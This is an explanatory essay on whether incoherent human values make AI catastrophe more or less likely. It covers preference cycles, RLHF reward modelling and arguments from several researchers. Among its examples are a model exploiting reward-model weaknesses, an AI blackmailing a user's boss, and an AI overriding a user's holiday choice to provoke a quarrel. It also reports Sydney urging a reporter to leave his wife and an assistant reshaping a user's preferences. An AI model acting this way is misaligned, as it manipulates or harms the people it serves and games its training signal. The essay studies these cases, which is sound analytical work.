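# Whether incoherent human values make AI catastrophe more likely or less likely

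## What incoherent values are and how an AI learns from them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Those values conflict, both within one person and between people, and people disagree about how this affects the risk that a badly aligned AI causes a catastrophe. Some argue that incoherent values give less reason to expect one, since a system can hardly be "misaligned with human values" if those values offer no consistent target. Others argue that incoherence makes a catastrophe more likely, because a powerful system trained on contradictory feedback can exploit the contradictions, or settle them arbitrarily in a way that nobody can later undo.

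Values are incoherent, as the term is used here, when no single consistent ranking of outcomes can represent them. This can happen in several ways, and a training method that handles one may fail on another.

### Four kinds of incoherence

Someone looking for a flat has three offers, at £900, £1,000 and £1,100 a month, and each more expensive flat is a little larger than the one before. She prefers the £1,000 flat to the £900 one because the extra space seems worth £100, and she prefers the £1,100 flat to the £1,000 one for the same reason. But when she compares the £900 flat with the £1,100 one, £200 seems too much to add, so she prefers the cheaper flat and her preferences form a cycle. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, the independent researchers Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain such cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.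 This fits the example, since she chooses by size when the rents are £100 apart and by price when they are £200 apart.

Other preferences change with time or with how a choice is presented. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will not refill it. The paper models a person as an impulsive self that takes the next chip and a reflective self that has a target number in mind. A host who refills the bowl, thinking the guest wants more, makes things worse. The paper counts the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is reasonable, but the host could not learn to do so from the guest's behaviour alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that the visual display of options influences which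 one people prefer, and that preferences can shift while a person judges many examples in a row.

Sometimes people have no ranking of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good, which the paper calls a preferential gap. If she did regard them as equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the matter, but with a preferential gap she may remain just as torn.

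The last kind of incoherence can arise in a group even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three flatmates are ordering dinner. Ana ranks pizza over curry over sushi, Ben ranks curry over sushi over pizza, and Chloe ranks sushi over pizza over curry. Each ranking is consistent, but two out of three flatmates prefer pizza to curry, two out of three prefer curry to sushi, and two out of three prefer sushi to pizza. This is a Condorcet cycle, a series of three or more options in which a majority prefers each option to the next, and the last option to the first. The groups holding these three rankings don't have to be equal in size. In the version that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works through, the cycle persists as long as each group makes up less than half of the population.

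It is less clear how often such cycles occur among real answers to real questions. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, sampled the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each person draws a ranking independently from the same random process, in which no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real opinions may be more lopsided. The proof also guarantees only one cycle, which, among thousands of possible answers, might involve three bad ones that no sensible system would give.

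Disagreement that doesn't produce a cycle in majority preferences is a milder form of incoherence between people. A single ranking can then represent what majorities want, but it leaves out what minorities want.

### How training turns comparisons into behaviour

Developers teach human preferences to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model towards answers that people prefer when they compare several. Lambert explains that RLHF is now only one part of the work that follows a model's initial training, alongside imitation of example answers and practice on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Taste and values still come in mostly through RLHF, because questions such as which of two condolence letters is better have no checkable answer. Developers also let AI systems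 do some of the judging, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models as unknown.

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then on good example answers, so that it answers questions tolerably well. This becomes the reference model. Human annotators then read a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. Some developers have let annotators use an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. The resulting data records which answer won each comparison, and a winning answer may still be a bad one.

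To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

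The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. (The score also depends on the prompt, which the formula leaves out for brevity.)

Two features of this assumption matter for incoherent values. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions the same. They also note that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Suppose that 73% of the recorded choices favour one answer. Every annotator might lean mildly towards it and waver, or 73% of them might be firmly for it and 27% firmly against. The formula assigns a gap of 1 in both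 cases, so it treats a real conflict between people as if it were hesitation.

Developers then build the reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a single score. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs the score, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no annotator has read. It is also a proxy, a measure that training optimizes in place of what people value.

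In the last step the language model itself changes. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the same probability in the reference model. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers that the new model gives. The number $\tau$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model has weaknesses, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a model that can move freely may exploit them without giving better answers.

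This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference model's probability for an answer and multiply it by an exponential of the score. Imagine two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with scores that differ by 1. At $\tau = 1$ the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\tau = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Without any penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi set out, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer, and this holds however small its lead.

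Researchers do use small values of $\tau$. When Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, they tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.001 worked best by their measure of preferred answers. However, the formula describes perfect optimization, and actual training stops well short of it. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the result usually falls somewhere between the pretrained model and a model that puts all its probability on one winner. Training longer or using a smaller $\tau$ moves the result closer to the winner. Both increase the system's optimizing power, meaning how far it can push the score.

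### Why one number per answer cannot represent a cycle

No set of scores can match the flatmates' majority preferences. Pizza would need a higher score than curry, curry a higher score than sushi, and sushi a higher score than pizza, so pizza's score would have to be greater than itself. Neither more data nor a larger reward model can fix this.

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove the converse. Leaving ties aside, if the answers contain no Condorcet cycle, then some set of scores ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair. So if the scores only have to show which answer the majority prefers in each pair, cycles are the sole obstacle.

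The Bradley-Terry model requires more than that, because its scores must also match the sizes of the majorities. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds for pizza over curry is $r(\text{pizza}) - r(\text{curry})$, and likewise for the other pairs, so the three log-odds around the loop must add up to zero. The flatmates' two-to-one majorities each have log-odds of $\ln 2$, which add up to about 2.08, so no set of scores can match them all. If annotators with the flatmates' tastes compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every dish the same score and predicts a coin flip for each pair, although each pair had a clear majority. If they compare some pairs more often than others, one dish comes out ahead only because the comparisons were uneven.

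The other kinds of incoherence get lost in different ways. A reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as inputs, so the fit averages over the hour, the annotator's mood and the order of the answers on the screen. A preferential gap disappears because the model gives each answer a numerical score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher. Annotators who are torn between two answers but have to pick one may split about evenly, and the model then scores the answers equally. If one answer is slightly improved, the model scores it above the other, even though the annotators still don't prefer either.

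This limitation comes from using a single score. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the best known of them, direct preference optimization, still relies on the same hidden scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun observe. Other methods can represent a cycle because they learn the probability of each pairwise preference directly, but a system trained this way must still choose an answer when it has to give one. A trained system's settlement is the trade-off between conflicting values that it actually acts on. The higher-risk view is largely a worry about bad settlements, particularly under lock-in, where one settlement governs and nobody can revise it any more.

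### Catastrophe, reasons and causes

"Catastrophe" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or a permanent loss of most of what people value. These don't always occur together. People might survive for centuries under AI systems that they can no longer correct or switch off. They might also keep the ability to switch AI off, never see a reason to use it, and still lose most of what they value through steps that each seemed acceptable.

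Incoherence matters more for some of the three kinds of catastrophe than for others. The flatmates cannot agree on dinner, but all of them rank being poisoned last. In the same way, a population with thoroughly cyclic preferences about privacy or taxation can be united against extinction. Loss of control is a little harder, since people who agree that someone should control the AI may disagree about who. Loss of most of what people value is the hardest case, because recognizing it requires an account of what people value, and incoherence makes that account difficult to give. An argument from incoherence may therefore seriously weaken the case for fearing one kind of catastrophe without weakening the case for fearing another.

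Whether incoherent values weaken an argument for AI risk is a different question from whether they change the probability of harm. The first is about reasons to expect harm and the second is about its causes, and the two sides can easily talk past each other if they confuse them. Suppose an engineer's report predicts that a bridge will collapse, but the engineer turns out to have inspected a different bridge. Discovering the mistake removes one reason to expect a collapse but leaves the steel in the same condition, whereas rust would weaken the steel itself.

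The lower-risk and higher-risk views can both be right. In an invented example, a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, mainly because she has read that advanced AI will be misaligned with human values. After learning how incoherent those values are, she decides that the argument is weaker than she thought and lowers her estimate to 4%, as the lower-risk view recommends. She may also believe that the chance would be only 2% if people's values were coherent, in which case she agrees with the higher-risk view that incoherence adds to the danger. The two views conflict only if a defender of the lower-risk view also claims that incoherence itself makes AI safer.

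The natural way to isolate the effect of incoherent values is to compare the AI with one that has the same design, computing power, quantity of feedback and KL penalty, but was trained by people whose values were coherent. Comparing it with a world without AI would measure the danger of AI as a whole. Coherent people can still be cruel, so the imagined annotators should resemble the real ones in everything except their consistency. That still leaves some freedom, because there is more than one way to make a person consistent. The flat-hunter could give up any one of her three preferences, and each choice would lead her to rent a different flat.

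## The case that incoherence lowers the risk

Few people argue that AI catastrophe is unlikely solely because human values are incoherent. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an informal online catalogue, sorts several dozen sceptical positions into five groups, from the claim that superhuman AI will never arrive to the claim that an AI takeover would be good. It has no entry for incoherent human values, but it includes the related claims that mistakes in an AI's goals will still have tolerable results and that AI systems won't pursue goals at all.

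The view that incoherence lowers the risk draws on four arguments that people usually make separately, and a reader can accept any of them without the others. The first is that if humans have no coherent set of values, an AI can't fail to match it. The second is that many outcomes are acceptable under loose values. The third is that people have always lived with conflicting values. The fourth is that inconsistent feedback produces an AI with inconsistent goals, which is less dangerous than one that pursues a single goal.

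### No target, no miss

The objection that there is no target takes aim at an argument with four premises:

1. There is such a thing as human values.
2. People broadly share them.
3. It would be catastrophic if AI systems lacked them.
4. They are an extremely narrow target, so developers will miss it without an exceptional effort.

"Human values" can mean at least three things, and the objection is that each meaning makes at least one premise false, even though every premise sounds plausible by itself.

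"Human values" may mean the aims people pursue in their own lives, such as money, status and happiness for themselves and their families. People don't share these aims, because one person's promotion does nothing for a stranger's career. In this sense there are about eight billion separate sets of values, and the collection changes with every birth and death. If losing such values were a catastrophe, the passage of time would also be one, because almost everyone who was alive a hundred years ago has died and the values of that time have nearly vanished.

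"Human values" may instead mean the rules that let people live together, such as laws, institutions and social norms. People do broadly share the basic ones, and losing them would be terrible, but they are not a narrow target. Rules against murder, theft and assault are simple enough that very different societies, and perhaps even aliens, could arrive at them independently.

The third meaning is culture, in the sense of languages, tastes and styles. These are intricate and would be hard to reproduce exactly, but a change in them is not a catastrophe. A cultural change might be catastrophic if it wrecked laws and institutions, but the harm would then come from losing rules for living together.

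The objection is right that the argument slides between meanings, but the fear of AI doesn't need all four premises in this form. Suppose a property company demolishes a block of forty flats with the tenants' belongings inside. The demolition ruins every tenant's plans for their home, even if those plans have no goal in common. In the same way, an AI's actions could be terrible by each person's own standards, however much those standards differ. The point about the passage of time is weaker too, since most people who died in the last century wanted their children to outlive them.

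The claim about rules matters most for safety, and opponents have two replies to it. The first is that an AI might follow rules much like ours without counting humans among the persons those rules protect. Humans have never applied "do not murder" to animals, and people who committed atrocities have usually begun by denying that their victims were fully persons. Defenders answer that AI systems will learn from human data and work in a human economy, under a legal system that already treats humans as persons. They expect AI to inherit these concepts, much as the United States inherited legal principles from Britain.

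The other reply is that people mostly obey rules because they are inclined to or because others can punish them, and neither might be true of an AI. Knowing a rule is not enough to make someone follow it, as burglars know that burglary is illegal. The defenders answer that they were only claiming something about how narrow the target is, and never said AI would automatically follow the rules. This answer is consistent, but it gives up most of what a worried reader would want from the argument. If the basic rules are easy to learn, developers have one fewer problem, but they still have to make a system follow those rules when it could get away with breaking them.

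The rules are also an odd argument for the lower-risk view. They are easy for developers to hit because they are simple and nearly everyone agrees on them, which makes them about the most coherent part of human values. If that makes AI safer, then coherence is what lowers the risk. The objection removes one argument for expecting a catastrophe, that developers must hit a tiny shared target, but it gives no reason to think that an AI trained by people with conflicting values will do less harm than one trained by people whose values agree.

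### Values that tolerate many outcomes

Another argument is that human values do provide a target for AI alignment, and that this target is large. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people's values would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, so human values occupy a region of possible values rather than a point. If an AI's values fell inside this region, a given person should expect a future controlled by the AI to be, on average, no worse than one controlled by other people. Grace suggests that even one person's values may form a region, because she might reach different conclusions depending on chance events during her reflection. A slightly misaligned AI could then have values that she would have reached herself if her reflection had gone differently.

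Grace also doubts that small errors are disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, argued that value is fragile. If a designer left out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, the future might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look right. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. An AI that learns values from many examples might likewise get them a little wrong without leaving any out.

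She acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough, and that in some directions even the smallest deviation may be too large. A system might also only pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

A further difficulty is that "loose" can mean either that people want different things or that each person is vague about what she wants. Suppose Ama, Bela and Cora share an office. Ama is comfortable between 17 and 20 degrees, Bela between 19 and 22, and Cora between 21 and 24. Every temperature from 17 to 24 suits at least one of them, so the region of acceptable temperatures, in Grace's sense, is seven degrees wide. Yet no temperature suits all three, and a new colleague with unusual tastes would widen the region without making agreement any easier. Now suppose each of them is vaguer about what she wants, so that Ama accepts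 16 to 22, Bela 17 to 23, and Cora 18 to 24. Any temperature from 18 to 22 then suits all three.

When each person's values are vague, it is easier to find an outcome that nobody minds. Disagreement between people may not lower the risk, because it only makes it easier to find an outcome that somebody likes. Vinding notes in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that some people think the ideal future population is zero, while others, including many classical utilitarians, think it should be very large. An AI that set out to reduce the population to zero would cause human extinction, even though its values would be well within the range that humans hold.

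Cyclic preferences don't make someone tolerant of different outcomes either. A flat-hunter who prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A will always prefer another flat to the one she gets.

This leaves preferential gaps and vagueness as the kinds of incoherence that could lower the risk. If people have no settled view about large parts of the future, an AI can decide those parts in many ways without frustrating anyone. It has more room for error than an AI serving people with firm, exact views about everything. How much more depends on how steeply people's losses grow as the outcome moves away from what they want. The benefit applies mainly to the risk of losing most of what people value, since people are seldom vague about extinction. A person can also have a preferential gap between two options that both involve a serious loss, as did the woman choosing between poverty and political freedom.

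Abundance might ease the conflicts between people's values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who argues that superintelligence would create so much wealth that people with rival values would no longer have to compete for resources and could all get what they want at once. This is plausible when one person wants a large garden and a neighbour wants a laboratory, but less so when people's values concern the world as a whole, because no amount of wealth produces a future that is both empty and full of people. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two still compete if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects. The speaker's argument also assumes a superintelligence that shares its wealth with people,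 so it is hardly evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

### People have always lived with conflicting values

People have long disagreed about religion, property and the good life, and most have still managed to live side by side. An AI may not need to resolve these conflicts either. A commenter under the online post *I consider alignment impossible(yes, literally and completely)* argues that constant disagreement about basic values makes it impossible to get safety by aligning an AI with everyone, but that safety is still possible.

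In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) proposes that we should want an AI's behaviour to be almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. We ask no more of well-behaved people or trained animals. A good neighbour has to keep the noise down and avoid endangering others, but she doesn't have to share anyone's ranking of all possible futures.

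People do seem to get along despite their conflicting values, which defeats any argument that AI must be dangerous simply because people can't agree on its values. But this doesn't show that the conflicts lower the probability of harm, because people get along through courts, elections, separate households and, often, a rough balance of power. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She adds that such incentives probably restrain a smaller range of values in more capable creatures, such as advanced AI. Human history is therefore evidence of how conflicting values work out among beings of about equal strength, and much weaker evidence about an AI that no longer has to bargain. Living among other people also slows down anyone who tries to settle a conflict for good, and an AI may or may not face the same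 obstacles.

Disagreement between people might itself protect against catastrophe. People who disagree may refuse to hand all power to one AI and instead build many with different aims, each of which has reasons to resist a takeover by another. The *Taxonomy* lists a similar position, in which many AI systems appear within a short time, can't coordinate especially well, and prefer to preserve existing laws and property because it suits them. In that case, incoherence between people would lower the risk in a way that might not be available to people with identical values. But this requires the AI systems to be roughly equal in power and to coordinate poorly. Otherwise, the same disagreement might lead to a race in which each group tries to build the strongest AI before its rivals do. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

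### A muddled AI is not single-minded

The last and boldest argument is that incoherent human values make AI itself safer. On this view, an AI that learns from contradictory people will have contradictory tendencies, so it won't pursue one goal at everyone's expense.

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the fullest recent version of this case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Heylighen argues that evolution has given animals many partly independent mechanisms for choosing what to do, each of which acts as a substitute for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and curiosity guide behaviour in other situations, and nothing combines all these signals into a single score. As a result, people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember their diet when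 they are less hungry. Heylighen calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". When one concern favours an extreme course, others restrain it. A concern that had been overruled can also take over when circumstances change, as when an animal approaching food hears a twig crack and flees.

Heylighen argues that language models have picked up a similar mixture from human texts. Their answers to different prompts would imply inconsistent values if taken together, and they choose each continuation because it is plausible in its context. He applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. In Heylighen's view, a language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will look for better materials and machines, but it will never suggest using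 human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that we can dismiss scenarios in which a selfish AI overpowers or eliminates humanity.

He relies on inconsistent values, but at least as much on the claim that AI, unlike a living thing, has no drive to keep itself going and so has no reason of its own to seek power. A reader can accept his argument about competing values and reject this claim, or the reverse.

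Grace makes a similar argument about what she calls "pseudo-agents", systems that push towards some goal without consistently taking every opportunity to advance it. A household robot might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to tidy it. An AI working for a supermarket chain could make shrewd business plans without trying to manipulate everybody's brains. Grace thinks buyers may prefer such systems, because a strict maximizer with slightly wrong instructions would cause trouble for its owner before it endangered the world. But she also says that humans, who are pseudo-agents themselves, already seem close enough to maximizers to be alarming. She guesses that current AI resembles the robot with reflexes, but adds that current systems aren't the concern.

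The argument works only if contradictory feedback makes the AI itself contradictory and a contradictory AI is less dangerous. If the argument works, it shows that incoherent human values make harm less likely, rather than just weakening a reason to expect harm. That would directly contradict the view that incoherence raises the risk.

Heylighen himself gives a reason to doubt that the contradictions will survive training. He grants that if a developer forced a model to maximize one measure, the model would look for loopholes, and that stronger pressure would make this worse. He compares the result to King Midas, who lost his food and his family after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. RLHF applies a mild form of this pressure, because it trains the model towards a single score even when the judgements behind that score conflict. Contradictions in the feedback therefore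 may not reappear in the AI. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, would support Heylighen's answer if true.

Heylighen also thinks that a strict maximizer, if a developer did build one, would be helpless because it could never work through all the possible consequences of its actions. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences of moves, more than any computer could examine. But chess programs still beat the best human players, because they only need to find better moves than their opponents do. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps a great deal in chess but says that it helps much less in the open world, where reliable information is scarce. That may be so, but his argument then depends on how much can be predicted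 in politics or biology, rather than on the size of the search space.

An AI with incoherent values could still be harmful. Humans are the standard example of creatures with conflicting motives, and Heylighen himself mentions their wars, coups and poisonings. He attributes these to an evolved desire for dominance that he says AI lacks. Yet he also describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for incriminating facts to blackmail the user's boss, and he says developers need to train such behaviour out. Blackmail is a more plausible step in a human story than feeding people into a paperclip factory. His argument therefore rules out bizarre catastrophes much better than it rules out the kinds humans cause, which an AI might carry out with superhuman ability.

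Competing concerns can also keep each other in check only if all of them are present. Someone who is both thrifty and generous may handle money sensibly, but an AI that learned her thrift well and her generosity badly would be worse than either she or a random mixture of her motives. Contradictory values are a safeguard for people partly because each person has the whole set, and training isn't guaranteed to copy all of it.

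### The same premise with other conclusions

Several writers agree that human values are ill-defined but don't conclude that there is less to fear. Vinding, who states the premise about as strongly as anyone, argues that people disagree with each other and that even one person's preferences can't determine what an AI should do in future, because no brain holds enough information to rank more than a small fraction of the situations that may arise. He compares the task to predicting what someone will want for dinner in twenty years, from dishes whose ingredients nobody has invented yet. A little new information can also reverse a person's moral views, and he reports that a modest number of arguments turned him from a classical into a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering. He calls a machine that does exactly what we would want a pipe dream. But he doesn't say that the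 danger is smaller than others believe, and he still thinks it makes sense to spend resources on safety, by looking for rules that people with strongly different values can accept as a compromise.

Minai, like Heylighen, takes living things as the model for intelligence, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. He says there is no unique set of values for AI to align with. He also expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a human being, will need autonomy, motivation and lifelong learning to be useful, and that these qualities would allow it to deceive and disobey. He foresees open-ended risks and leaves us to either live with them or hope that true AGI never arrives.

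*The Specification Trap* (2025) derives the premise from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, any single scoring function must weight these values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orderings, or leave part of them out. The paper gives this as a reason that aligning an AI with a fixed set of values is not enough to make it reliably safe. Others find the notion of human values too confused to use and would move safety work to methods that don't depend on it, such as confining AI systems or limiting what they can do.

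Heylighen and Minai can draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same premise because they expect different things from AI by default. The lack of a precise target for alignment hardly matters if an AI is harmless unless somebody forces a goal on it, but it means that one restraint is missing if a capable AI is dangerous unless something restrains it. Human values could be incoherent in either case, so anyone who argues from incoherent values to lower risk needs a separate argument that AI is harmless by default.

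The best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe often argue that it is unlikely without appealing to incoherent human values. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and open it by complaining that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their obvious commercial interest in the answer is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

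They mainly argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence from existing systems, that the bad behaviour seen so far looks human rather than alien, and that developers can fix problems step by step as AI gradually becomes more powerful. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts all of a network's parameters directly, so they expect developers to get something closer to what they train for. For example, they say a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

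This example has little to do with incoherent values, and it may even be a reason not to find them reassuring. How the child will turn out is predictable because everyone around her agrees. If half the adults praised moneylending and half condemned it, we could no longer use "you get what you train for" to predict what she will believe.

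## The case that incoherence raises the risk

People who think incoherence raises the risk argue that contradictory teaching doesn't stop an AI system from acting, so something other than the teaching must determine what it does. Similarly, a child whose elders disagree about moneylending will still form a view of it, and her view may depend on who happened to talk to her most.

*The self-unalignment problem* (2023), by the AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of this worry.

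### People made of parts

Kulveit and Hadshar point out that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it means to align an AI with a person depends on what the person is like. In their model, a person has parts with different goals, a picture of the world that all the parts share, and a procedure that turns what the parts want into action. One part of her might want to finish a report, another to see a friend and a third to go to bed early, and she ends up working on the report until midnight. The model also fits a group, where the parts are the members and the procedure might be a vote.

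"What she wants" could then mean several things. It could mean what the procedure produced, which was a long evening of work. It could mean what the parts want, although two of them got nothing. Or it could mean what a better procedure would have produced, which is perhaps that she finished the report at her friend's kitchen table. The result of that better procedure would be what economists call Pareto-optimal, meaning that no part could get more without another getting less.

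Kulveit and Hadshar test definitions of alignment by asking whether a person would count as aligned with herself. If alignment means giving every part of her what it wants, a person whose parts want conflicting things fails. They think that under most definitions, people either fail or it is unclear whether they pass. Alignment researchers know that people's values are incoherent, but many assume that a method designed for someone with coherent values will also work for real people. Kulveit and Hadshar disagree. They argue that every method handles incoherence somehow, even if its designers never thought about it, and they see problems with each way of handling it that they have found.

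### Aligning with the output, the parts or the whole

An AI can be aligned with what a person asks for or approves of, which is the output of the procedure that combines the wants of the person's different parts. Votes and choices represent those wants imperfectly, so this AI will keep neglecting some parts. A capable AI may also infer the parts and the procedure from the choices it sees, and it can then increase approval by changing the person. In one example, someone asks an AI assistant to help her be more productive at work. She also cares about friends, family, sports and art, and she would probably work more, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about them. The assistant may understand that she doesn't really want this, but it follows her request anyway.

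*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with an AI, measuring how well the AI satisfies those preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

Some of the harm in the work example could happen without incoherence, since someone with perfectly consistent values could also lose her love of sport to an assistant that took "more productive" too literally. But incoherence makes the change easier, because the priorities of the person in the example already shift with her mood and with how others present a choice. It also makes the change harder to recognize as harm, because part of her did want to care less about everything other than work.

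An AI can instead align with the parts. It might replace the person's own way of deciding with one that allows more time to think, or several AIs might each learn one person's preferences and negotiate. The danger is that the AI overrides a decision the person has actually made. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI to help choose a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and that she would leave if she reflected more. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the AI is right about her fear, she never agreed to this. If her parts and her decisions had agreed, the AI would have had no conflicting conclusion to act on.

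The remaining option is to train a large model to represent everything about a person, including the parts, the procedure and the picture of the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think that language models do something like this, and that it is the default if developers ignore the problem. They find it unclear what would happen next, but expect that the copy would usually get far more computing power than the person had. Suppose someone cares about winning at chess and about being fair to future generations. Working out whether a move wins takes much less computation than working out what fairness to future generations requires. If the copy had a thousand times more computing power, the two concerns might keep their old balance, or one might overwhelm the other, and it isn't obvious that the old balance would still be right. The result may depend more on how the copy grows than on what the person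 wanted.

Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the confusion with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people saw a system that had gone rogue. But the reporter presumably wanted to get a shocking story and keep his marriage, and he did both. Microsoft wanted its chatbot to be engaging without offending anyone, and one part of the company may have enjoyed the attention while another worried about bad publicity. Kulveit and Hadshar say that all of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned under some way of handling these conflicts, so developers who haven't chosen a way could end up with almost any behaviour. They don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

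The objection that there is no target to miss relies on the same looseness. Its defenders conclude that calling an AI misaligned tells us little, and Kulveit and Hadshar conclude the same about calling it aligned. Both can be right, and if they are, a developer's announcement that a system is aligned is no reason to worry less about it.

### Leaving the problem to later AIs

One response is to build a capable AI that is roughly aligned and let it work out what people with conflicting values want. Kulveit and Hadshar trace this approach to Yudkowsky, who set aside almost everything about the humans and tried to solve alignment for an AI of any strength, including one that could copy a strawberry cell by cell. They object that today's systems already act for people whose values conflict, and that such a powerful AI will mostly develop out of weaker ones. Some way of handling these conflicts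 will therefore be in use at every stage.

Handing the problem to an AI also requires one that people can trust with it. For instance, an AI might put people in a protected place and let them deliberate for thousands of years. Kulveit and Hadshar like this idea, but they say an AI able to arrange this without spoiling the deliberation would already need to be well aligned.

Their point about today's systems supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. A system can handle a conflict badly without causing a catastrophe as long as people can still correct it, and developers may learn from its mistakes. Delay is dangerous if people can no longer replace the early, clumsy answers by the time the systems become powerful.

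Another response is to ask people how they want conflicts among their own preferences resolved. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The second desire is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. But she may also dislike the anxious, health-obsessed person she would become if she always followed her meta-preferences. Kulveit and Hadshar expect that a person's preferences and meta-preferences can settle into many stable combinations, perhaps infinitely many, so the conflict reappears at the level of meta-preferences.

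Charlie Steiner, commenting on *The self-unalignment problem*, replied that many of these combinations are good and that nobody should expect a single correct one. He thought we only need a process of reasoning that we can trust by our own standards. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about the number of possible outcomes than about starting a process that nobody understands. He would trust people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful language models that each decided how to train the next. Steiner accepted this. If Kulveit is right, incoherence does most harm when the process is poorly understood, and understanding it better would reduce the danger even if people stayed as conflicted as they are.

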